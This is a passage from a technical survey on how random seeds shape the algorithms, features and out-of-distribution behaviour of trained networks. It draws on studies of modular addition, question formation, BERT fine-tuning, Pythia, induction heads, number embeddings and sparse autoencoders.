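The distinction between Clock and Pizza holds up, at least for the two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely. The Pizza formula describes an intact network's scores, and it also predicts which questions the network gets wrong after losing most of its circles. The same prediction would have been wrong for Model B. Repeating the removal on a few hundred networks with learned attention would show whether Model B is typical.

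The evidence for approximate cosets is weaker. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they note that the theorem holds for every wave. The definition allows a run of any length, so in the example with modulus 67, the 33 numbers where the wave is positive count as one approximate coset. Knowing that a neuron is active on such a set therefore adds nothing to knowing that its input is a wave. The logarithmic growth is a real prediction, but its derivation uses only the sum of cosines, not cosets, so it supports the broader class of networks that add up scores from several circles.

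Exact cosets allow a sharper test, since a network that approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem might use frequencies that share a factor with the modulus more often than others. Across 5,000 networks trained with modulus 66, all architectures did so. In MLPs trained with modulus 91 and 100,000 seeds, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were with the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues count both results as support, the first because the networks use cosets more often and the second because the results are similar for prime and composite moduli, but this experiment cannot test a theory that fits either outcome.

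In the runs with modulus 91, networks with frequency 2 were less likely than usual to have frequency 1 or 4, which supports a prediction of the cosine formula. In the earlier example with p = 11, the right answer had the smaller lead exactly when one frequency in the pair was double the other. Each frequency is equally likely on its own, but training seems to produce fewer combinations that separate the answers poorly. The distribution of frequency sets across seeds is therefore not uniform, at least in these MLPs.

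The geometric account predicted a disc or a torus from the neurons' phases, and the disc in Model B was a new discovery. The shape also predicts how groups of neurons respond. In the three architectures with discs, they respond most strongly when a and b are close together on the circle, while in the architecture with a torus they respond about equally to all questions. These successes depend on distinguishing discs from tori, and treating both as one class because one is a projection of the other would lose the prediction. The account therefore gives better evidence for two kinds of network, divided by how the architecture combines its inputs, than for one universal kind.

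Wu and colleagues' guarantees are the strictest version of the test, because they cover every question and allow for every deviation from the ideal. Their unified account passes it for nearly half of the networks. That is enough reason to prefer it to the two older explanations, but it doesn't show that all seeds lead to this algorithm.

Recurrent networks show that a coarser description can be useful without being trivial. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares networks of different architectures on three tasks. The geometry of their internal states varied considerably with the architecture and type of neuron, but the arrangement of their fixed points, the states in which a network stays if its input doesn't change, varied far less. When the task was to produce a sine wave, all the networks relied on nearly the same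 simple oscillation. A shared arrangement of fixed points should also predict where a network's state drifts after a disturbance, and researchers could test this on architectures they hadn't used to find the pattern.

The comparison works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so it leaves out the networks that differ most obviously. But for each task, the vast majority of the trained networks had the same number, so this restriction alone is unlikely to have produced the similarity.

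## When does the seed decide the algorithm itself?

In modular addition, the seed affects which frequencies a network uses, but every set of frequencies leads to the same answers. In many other tasks, the training examples fit two rules that give different answers on inputs unlike the training data. Two copies of a network can then score equally well on an ordinary test while following different rules, and differ only in their answers to those unfamiliar inputs (their out-of-distribution behaviour).

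### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers form many questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "does", to the front of the sentence, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so applying it requires working out which clause each verb belongs to.

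The two rules produce different questions when a clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main verb, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle." The hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", which is ungrammatical.

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks only on questions for which both rules give the same result. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the rules differ and recorded how often the question began with the main clause's auxiliary. The networks almost always began the question with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so a low score generally means a network followed the linear rule.

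The researchers combined three types of recurrent unit with three forms of attention and trained each combination with 100 seeds. The median scores were:

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention based on position | Attention based on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The training setup therefore has a large effect, and some of the details that matter have no obvious connection to grammar. For example, keeping the internal values of the LSTM with position-based attention within a fixed range raised its median from 5 to 43 per cent.

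Scores varied widely between seeds, which the medians do not show. Simple networks with content-based attention scored from 17 to 90 per cent, although they differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. At this setting, we could not predict from the setup alone which rule a new network would follow.

Architecture can make one rule more likely without ruling out the other. McCoy and colleagues compared GRUs without attention with networks built around each sentence's grammatical tree. When the training examples clearly supported one rule, both types learned it and chose the right first word every time. With ambiguous examples, median first-word accuracy was 99 per cent for the tree-based networks and 1 per cent for the GRUs.

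### Which sentences make the seeds agree

Data can matter as much as architecture. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on the same task, with 50 seeds for each version of the data. The training data contained ambiguous questions, along with statements that the network only had to repeat. Only the statements differed between versions.

Some of the statements were *centre-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end. All the networks scored 100 per cent on ordinary test questions. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, most networks followed it. The statements thus strongly influenced how the networks formed questions,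 even though the networks never had to turn those statements into questions.

The researchers argue that a network can usually predict the next word in a right-branching sentence from just the words immediately before it. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of two subjects and match each to its verb, which a tree structure does more efficiently than a list of neighbouring words.

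Mixing the two kinds of statement made the results depend more on the seed. Some networks settled on one rule and ended with either 100 or 0 per cent accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules. Others kept switching during training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A network that alternated between 20 and 60 per cent would have an instability of 40 percentage points, and a settled one would have an instability close to zero.

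The measured accuracy of the unsettled networks depends on when training stops, so their final scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The peaks at those two values are clear only without these networks. The seed therefore affects both whether a network settles on a rule and which rule it settles on.

The seed's influence also depends on how varied the sentence structures are. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different structures, training was stable, but the networks only memorized patterns. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures similar to those they had seen and behaved randomly on others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable and the outcome depended on the seed. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

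### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

Different seeds can also produce models that generalize differently when nobody has designed the training data to be ambiguous. In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

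On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two networks gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions on average. The researchers then used a diagnostic test called HANS, which contains pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." A network that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that the first sentence implies the second.

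The most variable category had five kinds of sentence pair, all with "does not follow" as the correct answer:

| Difficulty in the pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

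On passive sentences, every network did far worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the same networks' accuracy ranged from zero to two-thirds. Out-of-distribution behaviour can therefore be predictable for one kind of input and depend on the seed for another.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training has many *local minima*, settings of the weights where every small change increases the loss. If several of these are equally easy to reach, small differences in the initial weights or the order of the examples determine which one a network reaches. The researchers expected even more variation if someone repeated BERT's pretraining with different seeds.

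### Do the different networks lie in separate basins?

One can imagine the loss as a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training moves downhill, and a *basin* is a valley where it can end. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the 100 BERT networks lie in the same one. They blended the weights of two networks A and B,

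θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and measured the loss as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss rises along the way, a ridge separates the two networks on the straight line between them.

The researchers first compared the five networks that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Networks within each group were well connected to one another, but a ridge usually separated networks in different groups. These ridges appeared in the loss on ordinary examples, so that loss can reveal a difference that the standard test score barely shows.

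Using the size of the ridges as a measure of distance, Juneja and colleagues sorted all 100 networks into two groups:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 88 | 12 |
| Average on the standard test | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average on word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on word-overlap pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Neither group had learned the correct rule, since both did worse than guessing. The networks in the larger group seemed to use some grammar, but they tended to treat any complete clause of the first sentence as following from it. For example, they might label "The artist slept" as following from "If the artist slept, the actor ran." The smaller group seemed to treat sentences as unordered collections of words. The seed therefore affected which of two faulty shortcuts a network relied on.

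Calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the table, basin membership accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variance in accuracy on word-overlap pairs. The rest is variation within the groups, mostly the larger one. The groups' scores also probably overlap. The best network in the smaller group scored about 16 per cent, and if the larger group's scores follow a bell curve, about a tenth of its members scored lower. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the match when it calls splitting the networks by accuracy and splitting them by basin essentially equivalent.

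Longer training does not seem to move most networks out of the smaller basin. Juneja and colleagues followed another 100 copies of BERT as they learned to recognize paraphrased questions, a task that also produced two groups. Networks near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those well inside either group moved closer to its centre.

The ridges do not arise simply because the two networks order their neurons differently. A standard method for aligning the neurons within each attention head left their order unchanged, though it could have missed a better alignment. The researchers also found curved paths between the groups along which the ordinary loss hardly changed, so the basins are separate only along straight lines.

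Not every pretrained model produces such groups. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear groups.

### Two peaks and a misleading average

If runs fall into two groups, the average result may describe none of them. Suppose that a fraction q of the runs succeeds with an average score of s, and the others fail with an average score of f. The overall average is

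qs + (1 − q)f.

With success at 90 per cent and failure at 5 per cent, for example, this gives:

| Share of successful runs | Average score | Score of the middle run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.5% | about 5% |
| 45% | 43.3% | about 5% |
| 55% | 51.8% | about 90% |
| 70% | 64.5% | about 90% |

The average rises steadily, although no network scores near 50 per cent. The median score jumps once more than half of the runs succeed. Someone who trains only one network at each setting will probably also see a sudden jump, which may come earlier or later depending on the seed.

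*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Some researchers think such an ability requires a certain model size. Others think the jumps come from all-or-nothing measures, which give no credit for nearly right answers. Both groups usually look at one training run per model size.

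The researchers trained transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size to see the full distribution of results. They trained the networks on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the networks became wider or deeper, the most common accuracy jumped, while the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy mostly grew gradually.

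The only abrupt change in the distribution was the first appearance of successful runs, which came at three layers or, in a separate series that varied width, at two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Every seed fails below that capacity. Once a network reaches it, the outcome depends on the seed, and success becomes more likely as the network grows. On an easier task, counting from one number to another, the low cluster disappeared in the largest networks.

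A falling average can also hide improvement in the successful runs. In the counting task, widening the network at first lowered average accuracy and later raised it. The average initially fell because fewer runs learned a method that works for long sequences. The runs that did learn one kept improving as the network widened.

All-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the two clusters. The results still formed two clusters when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the largest error at any position in the answer.

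They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024. Instead of repeating the expensive pretraining, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and trained the whole model further, with 80 seeds for each mixture of data. The data combined news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The results for the version with half a billion parameters were:

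| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy on MMLU across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| more than 20% | all around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy. The models near zero had not learned to give a valid answer, so the two clusters differ mainly in whether the models follow the answer format and only partly in their knowledge. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored roughly 25 per cent or higher with every seed. If that holds for all 80 runs, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

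Larger networks are not always more predictable. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on question formation, with 90 per cent of the relevant statements centre-embedded. The accuracies of three-layer networks formed a single peak at about 70 per cent, and few of these networks followed either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100 per cent, but some ended at 0. Because the larger networks could follow a rule consistently, their accuracy depended more on which rule the seed led to. Some seeds led to the linear rule even when all the relevant statements were centre-embedded.

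### How the setup changes the odds

A landscape with two valleys, each representing a different rule, can explain how the same setup leads to either one. The random draws determine which side of the ridge a network starts on, and therefore which valley it reaches. The training setup determines the shape of the landscape and the spread of the starting points, and therefore the odds of reaching each valley.

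A simplified model with a single weight x shows how this works. Suppose that training changes x according to

dx/dt = x − x³ + h.

The number h stands for everything in the setup that favours one rule. At h = 0, the valleys are at −1 and 1, with a ridge between them at 0. Increasing h moves the ridge to the left, so more starting points lead to the right-hand valley. If the starting points follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the odds are:

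| h | Position of the ridge | Runs that end in the right-hand valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 69% |
| 0.2 | −0.21 | 85% |
| 0.3 | −0.34 | 95% |
| 0.4 | none | 100% |

At h = 0.3, five seeds would all give the same result about 79 per cent of the time, so an experimenter might conclude that every seed gives that result. Exceptions become impossible only above h = 0.385, where the left-hand valley disappears. If nearly all starting points lead to the same valley, a network can therefore learn the same rule on almost every seed even though a different rule remains possible.

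The choice among frequencies is a special case because the renaming symmetry described earlier makes them all equally likely when the modulus is prime. No such symmetry connects the hierarchical rule with the linear one, so the odds can take any value. In the BERT experiment, 12 of the 100 networks fell in the smaller group, which is compatible with a true probability of about 7 to 20 per cent.

Reducing the spread of starting points can have the same effect as moving the ridge. In the model with h = 0.1, reducing the standard deviation of the starting points from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the share of runs that end in the right-hand valley from 69 to 98 per cent. Juneja and colleagues reported a result consistent with this. They first trained only the classifier on top of BERT, with the other weights frozen, and then trained the whole network. The first stage has a single valley, so all runs should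 begin the second stage from nearly the same point. The clear split into groups disappeared, although a slight outlier remained.

The same explanation applies to the boundary between the Clock and the Pizza if the share of Clocks there rises gradually with the attention rate.

The model leaves out the order of the training examples, which keeps pushing a network in slightly different directions and can carry it over a low ridge. It also does not fit the unsettled networks of Qin and colleagues. Those networks' accuracy on the test sentences kept swinging after the training loss had levelled off, which suggests that they were moving across a nearly flat region where both rules fit the training data equally well. The curved paths between the two groups of BERT networks also suggest that a landscape with millions of dimensions can have ways around a ridge, even if training rarely finds them.

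### Recurrent networks with many solutions

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on simple memory and decision tasks to form hypotheses about how brains might solve them. If the solution depends on the seed, a single network is a poor basis for such hypotheses. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions among networks that had identical hyperparameters and produced the same outputs during training. Simplified descriptions of the networks' dynamics fell into a handful of classes. A network's internal activity on familiar inputs partly predicted its class, so researchers could sometimes tell the solutions apart without testing new inputs.

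An earlier comparison, described above, found nearly the same arrangement of fixed points in recurrent networks trained on a single task, even across architectures. The results are compatible because the tasks differed, and some tasks may allow more solutions than others.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the term *solution degeneracy* for the spread of internal solutions among equally successful networks. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, they developed a framework to measure and control this spread, and applied the framework to 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. They measured the spread separately in behaviour, neural dynamics (how a network's internal activity changes over time) and weights.

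Separate measurements are useful because part of a solution can be consistent across runs even when the overall solution varies. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on one task with one loss function developed several internal structures. But one feature was largely the same in every run: the group of neurons that produced the slowest rhythm worked relatively independently of the others.

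Even if every seed leads to the same solution, the task may have others that standard training doesn't find. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalizes each new network if its activity resembles that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the same tasks in ways that standard training had not produced. Standard networks often store information in states that stay fixed or change slowly, while these networks kept it in constantly changing patterns of activity. Some also did better on difficult out-of-distribution tests. In the two-valley picture, these solutions would be valleys that almost no ordinary starting point leads to.

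The setup can also reduce the number of equally good solutions. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) analyzed a simplified recurrent network whose internal activity fluctuates at random. They found that this noise can make some solutions better than others, even if all would be equally good without it. The noise can therefore make the solution depend less on the seed.

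## Does the division hold in language models?

In modular addition, every seed led to a similar procedure, and the random draws determined which frequencies it used. What is fixed in a language model is harder to identify because nobody has a full account of the procedures it uses. Researchers can still compare copies that differ only in the seed, one level of description at a time. Each copy needs its own *pretraining* run, in which a network with random weights learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Fine-tuned copies such as the 100 versions of BERT all start from the same pretrained weights, so comparing them misses most of what a seed could change.

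### Scores, answers and failed runs

Pythia is a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten runs per size. The seed determined the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences. An earlier collection, MultiBERTs (2021), contains 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds, but at only one size and with few snapshots from training.

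Models of the same size had much the same average accuracy on multiple-choice tests whatever their seed, with two exceptions, but their individual answers agreed less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 if two models give identical answers and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Agreement with the original run reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If each question has four options and both models choose each option equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. Two models that were each right on a random half of the questions, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options, would agree on only a third. Models trained with different seeds therefore have much in common beyond their scores.

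Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models begin by favouring the same wrong answers, and that they diverge once they learn something. The peak is therefore probably not a sign of shared knowledge.

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which has 410 million weights. The researchers defined an outlier as a run whose final accuracy on some test was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This rule can only detect rare failures. Among ten runs, a single bad one lies about 3 standard deviations below the mean if the others are equal, but three equally bad ones lie only about 1.5 below it, so the rule would miss all three. Seeds 3 and 4 were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss, which is separate evidence that they were unusual.

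The weights of the two outliers also developed differently. The researchers summarised each snapshot's weights with statistics such as their overall size, then used a statistical model to sort the snapshots into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers left this sequence long before their accuracy fell, and later returned to an earlier state. This difference was little use as an early warning, because reliably predicting final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent.

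Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read grammatical and other information from the models' internal activity. The probes for parts of speech, names, sentiment and four other properties did about equally well on every seed, and their accuracy rose at about the same stage of training. The same information is therefore available in every copy, but because the researchers trained a new probe for each model, the results don't show whether the copies encode it in the same way.

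### Neurons and attention heads

Individual neurons vary far more between seeds than scores do. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. They correlated the activity of neurons from different copies over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across seeds. The models may still learn the same features, because a network can spread one feature over many neurons and divide it up differently in each copy.

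The best-understood circuit in language models pairs two attention heads, an *induction head* and a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer. If a text contains "the cat" and later another "the", the induction head helps the model predict "cat" again. Together, the heads perform the same two-step lookup that Gibson and colleagues traced for inference from pairs.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, numbered 0 to 7. All four seeds developed the circuit, but in different heads:

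| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The positions of the induction heads differ between seeds for the same trivial reason that the positions of neurons do, which is that heads in one layer are interchangeable at the start. The number of induction heads also differs, with two in seeds 1 and 4 and one in seeds 2 and 3, and renumbering the heads cannot account for that. The seed therefore affects how the network divides the work among heads as well as which heads do it.

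The researchers gave every head a score, called its *susceptibility*, for each token in a sample of text. To calculate it, they made small random changes to the head's weights and measured whether the changes that harmed the model overall harmed its prediction of that token more or less than average. Each token then had sixteen scores, one per head. They used a program called UMAP to map the tokens, placing those with similar scores close together.

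The maps of the four seeds looked very alike. Each was long and thin, with beginnings of words, ends of words, numbers and repeated phrases in similar regions. This comparison ignores which head does which job, because renumbering the heads would reorder the sixteen scores without changing the distances between tokens.

Wang and colleagues judged the seeds to be alike by eye. They compared the maps and the curves showing how average scores changed during training, but calculated no measure of similarity between seeds. The long, thin shape of the maps is weak evidence of similarity. In the seed they examined most closely, a single direction, along which the scores of all heads rise or fall together, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and any network with such a dominant direction would produce a map of that shape. The arrangement of the token types along and across the map is better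 evidence, as is a separate analysis of each layer, in which the second most important direction picked out the heads of the induction circuit in all four seeds.

The seeds also differed in how one part of the map developed. Spaces that follow other spaces form a fin on the body, which seems to reflect some way of counting consecutive spaces. During training, a group of these tokens separated from the body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. All four maps had a fin at the end. The final structure may therefore vary less between seeds than its development does, although four seeds are too few to rule out exceptions.

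Induction heads also seem to form at a predictable time. Earlier studies found them in Pythia models of various sizes after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens of training. The accuracy of the PolyPythias models begins to rise at the lower end of this range for every seed, but van der Wal and colleagues did not look for the heads in each run.

### Do language models choose the same frequencies?

Language models represent numbers with waves, as networks trained on modular addition do, so the two can be compared directly. Many language models have a separate token, with its own embedding, for each whole number from 0 to 999. A Fourier transform of these embeddings, taken in numerical order, shows which waves they contain. In pretrained models, the waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stand out. In the terms used for modular addition, these have frequencies 500, 200 and 100.

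Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their representations of numbers. Two random sets of 63, drawn from the roughly 500 available frequencies, would have only about eight in common. The researchers found no such agreement for word pieces other than numbers.

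This differs from the result for modular addition, but the two are compatible because the earlier result depended on the renaming symmetry, which ordinary text does not have. People write 100 and 250 more often than 103 and 251, and they write numbers in base ten, so the data can favour some frequencies in every run.

The counts of each number in a text are enough to produce the pattern. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a Fourier transform to these counts, with no model involved, and found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They then replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the original counts and trained a transformer on the result. Its embeddings still had the peaks. Two models with the same strongest Fourier frequencies may therefore have learned only how often each number occurs.

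A stricter test is whether a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from its embedding. A peak at period 10 does not guarantee this, as a one-dimensional example adapted from a proof by Fu and colleagues makes clear. Write each number as n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit, and place it at the point

e(n) = r + Bm.

If B is 0.001, numbers ending in 0 lie close to 0, those ending in 1 lie close to 1, and so on, so the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1, the numbers 19, 28 and 37 all lie at 10, so their positions can't distinguish them. When the numbers are grouped by last digit, the groups' average positions are equally spaced in both cases, so the waves that repeat every ten numbers are equally strong. But when B is 1, the spread within each group obscures the differences between groups.

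Trained networks show the same gap. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures with about 300 million weights on the same text and measured how well a classifier could recover a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. The transformer scored 85. A recurrent network with LSTM units scored near zero, although its peak at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. A transformer trained on text with randomly replaced numbers also scored near zero. The score was 29 when number sequences were swapped between texts, which kept each number's numerical neighbours but removed the words around it. Whether the last digit can be recovered thus depends on data and architecture, even though the peaks appear in all cases.

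Those experiments varied the training setup. The most relevant test of the seed comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained transformers only on addition, with two seeds for each of two optimizers. On numbers with up to nine digits, all four runs developed peaks at the same frequencies, and classifiers recovered the last digit almost perfectly. On sums no greater than 999, the frequencies varied with both optimizer and seed. With one optimizer, only one of the two seeds led to a method that generalized beyond the training examples.

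The difference comes from the tokenizer, which splits a nine-digit number into three blocks of three digits, so the model has to add block by block. For example, 700 + 500 gives a block of 200 and carries 1. Each block of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, so waves whose periods divide 1,000 are useful. When all sums stay below 1,000, nothing wraps round, and the task does not favour those periods. The lack of a renaming symmetry is therefore not enough to fix the frequencies, and the training setup must also favour particular ones.

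Results in other number bases support this explanation. In models trained on six-digit sums in base 15, classifiers could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at seemingly arbitrary frequencies, and the classifiers failed. Fu and colleagues say this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller numbers with no common factor.

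The evidence for agreement on long sums is weak because each optimizer was run with only two seeds. Even if both seeds agree under one optimizer, up to 78 per cent of runs could still be exceptions.

### An instrument with its own seed

For most features, researchers have no Fourier transform to tell them where to look. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to split the activations of the model into simpler parts. If **h** is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder computes

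**z** = σ(W**h** + **b**)

**ĥ** = V**z** + **c**

and adjusts its own weights W, V, **b** and **c** to make **ĥ** as close to **h** as possible. The list **z** is usually much longer than **h**, but the function σ or an added penalty leaves only a few of its entries above zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of V is its direction in the model's activations. The full set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary. A feature might respond to percentage signs, for example, or to adverbs such as "often".

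The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so there are two seeds. The *model seed* is used to train the language model, and the *instrument seed* is used to train the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the instrument seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 in both W and V. In the 160-million-weight Pythia model, 42 per cent of the features were shared, compared with 30 per cent in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, where the dictionary was four times as large.

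Very small dictionaries give a different result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences a reasoning model writes while solving problems. Across five training seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3 per cent) matched.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. The average reappearance rate was about 75 per cent, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

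| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Agreement between instrument seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3 per cent |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75 per cent |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42 per cent |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30 per cent |

The table alone cannot show the effect of dictionary size, because the rows also differ in model and layer, and Gerasimov and colleagues used a more lenient rule that compared only the directions in V. But when Paulo and Belrose varied the size on a single model, agreement fell as the dictionary grew.

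The number of shared features can grow even as the percentage falls. In the last two rows, 42 per cent of 32,768 is about 13,800 features, while 30 per cent of 131,000 is about 39,000. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger dictionaries recover a growing list of real features, beginning with the most common. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, see their results as evidence against a universal list of features. Common features do persist, which supports Peng and colleagues' view for part of the dictionary, but this does not show that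 rarer features also have a fixed identity.

### Why disagreement between instruments is not disagreement between models

Both autoencoders in such a comparison examine the same model, with the same weights. Whatever differs between their dictionaries must come from the autoencoders.

They can disagree completely and still describe the same activity. Suppose that one dictionary contains the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains

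(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

Each set consists of three perpendicular directions of length 1, so either set can describe every point in the space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3. This is below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the two dictionaries count as having nothing in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappeared in GPT-2 were concentrated in a part of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and that this part was similar from one autoencoder to the next. This suggests that much of the instability comes from autoencoders using different axes within a shared region. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the whole space's dimension. Even a randomly chosen region of that size would contain about 60 per cent of a typical direction's squared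 length, so some overlap between autoencoders is unavoidable.

Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words. As a group, they also contributed less to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Removing them barely affected its accuracy, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The number of features that fail to reappear therefore exaggerates how much of the model's activity the autoencoders describe differently.

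To find out whether two *models* differ, one would need to train the model from two seeds, then train at least two autoencoders on each copy. The agreement between autoencoders on the same copy is the baseline. If the baseline is 42 per cent, then 40 per cent agreement between autoencoders on different copies would mean that the model seed made almost no difference, while 10 per cent would mean that it made a large difference. Features from different copies should be compared by the texts they respond to, because their directions may differ by a rotation of the whole space, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports.

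Training autoencoders from the same seed can also create false agreement between their features. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this contributed to an earlier study's finding that features in neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models match well.

### Small models, trained many times

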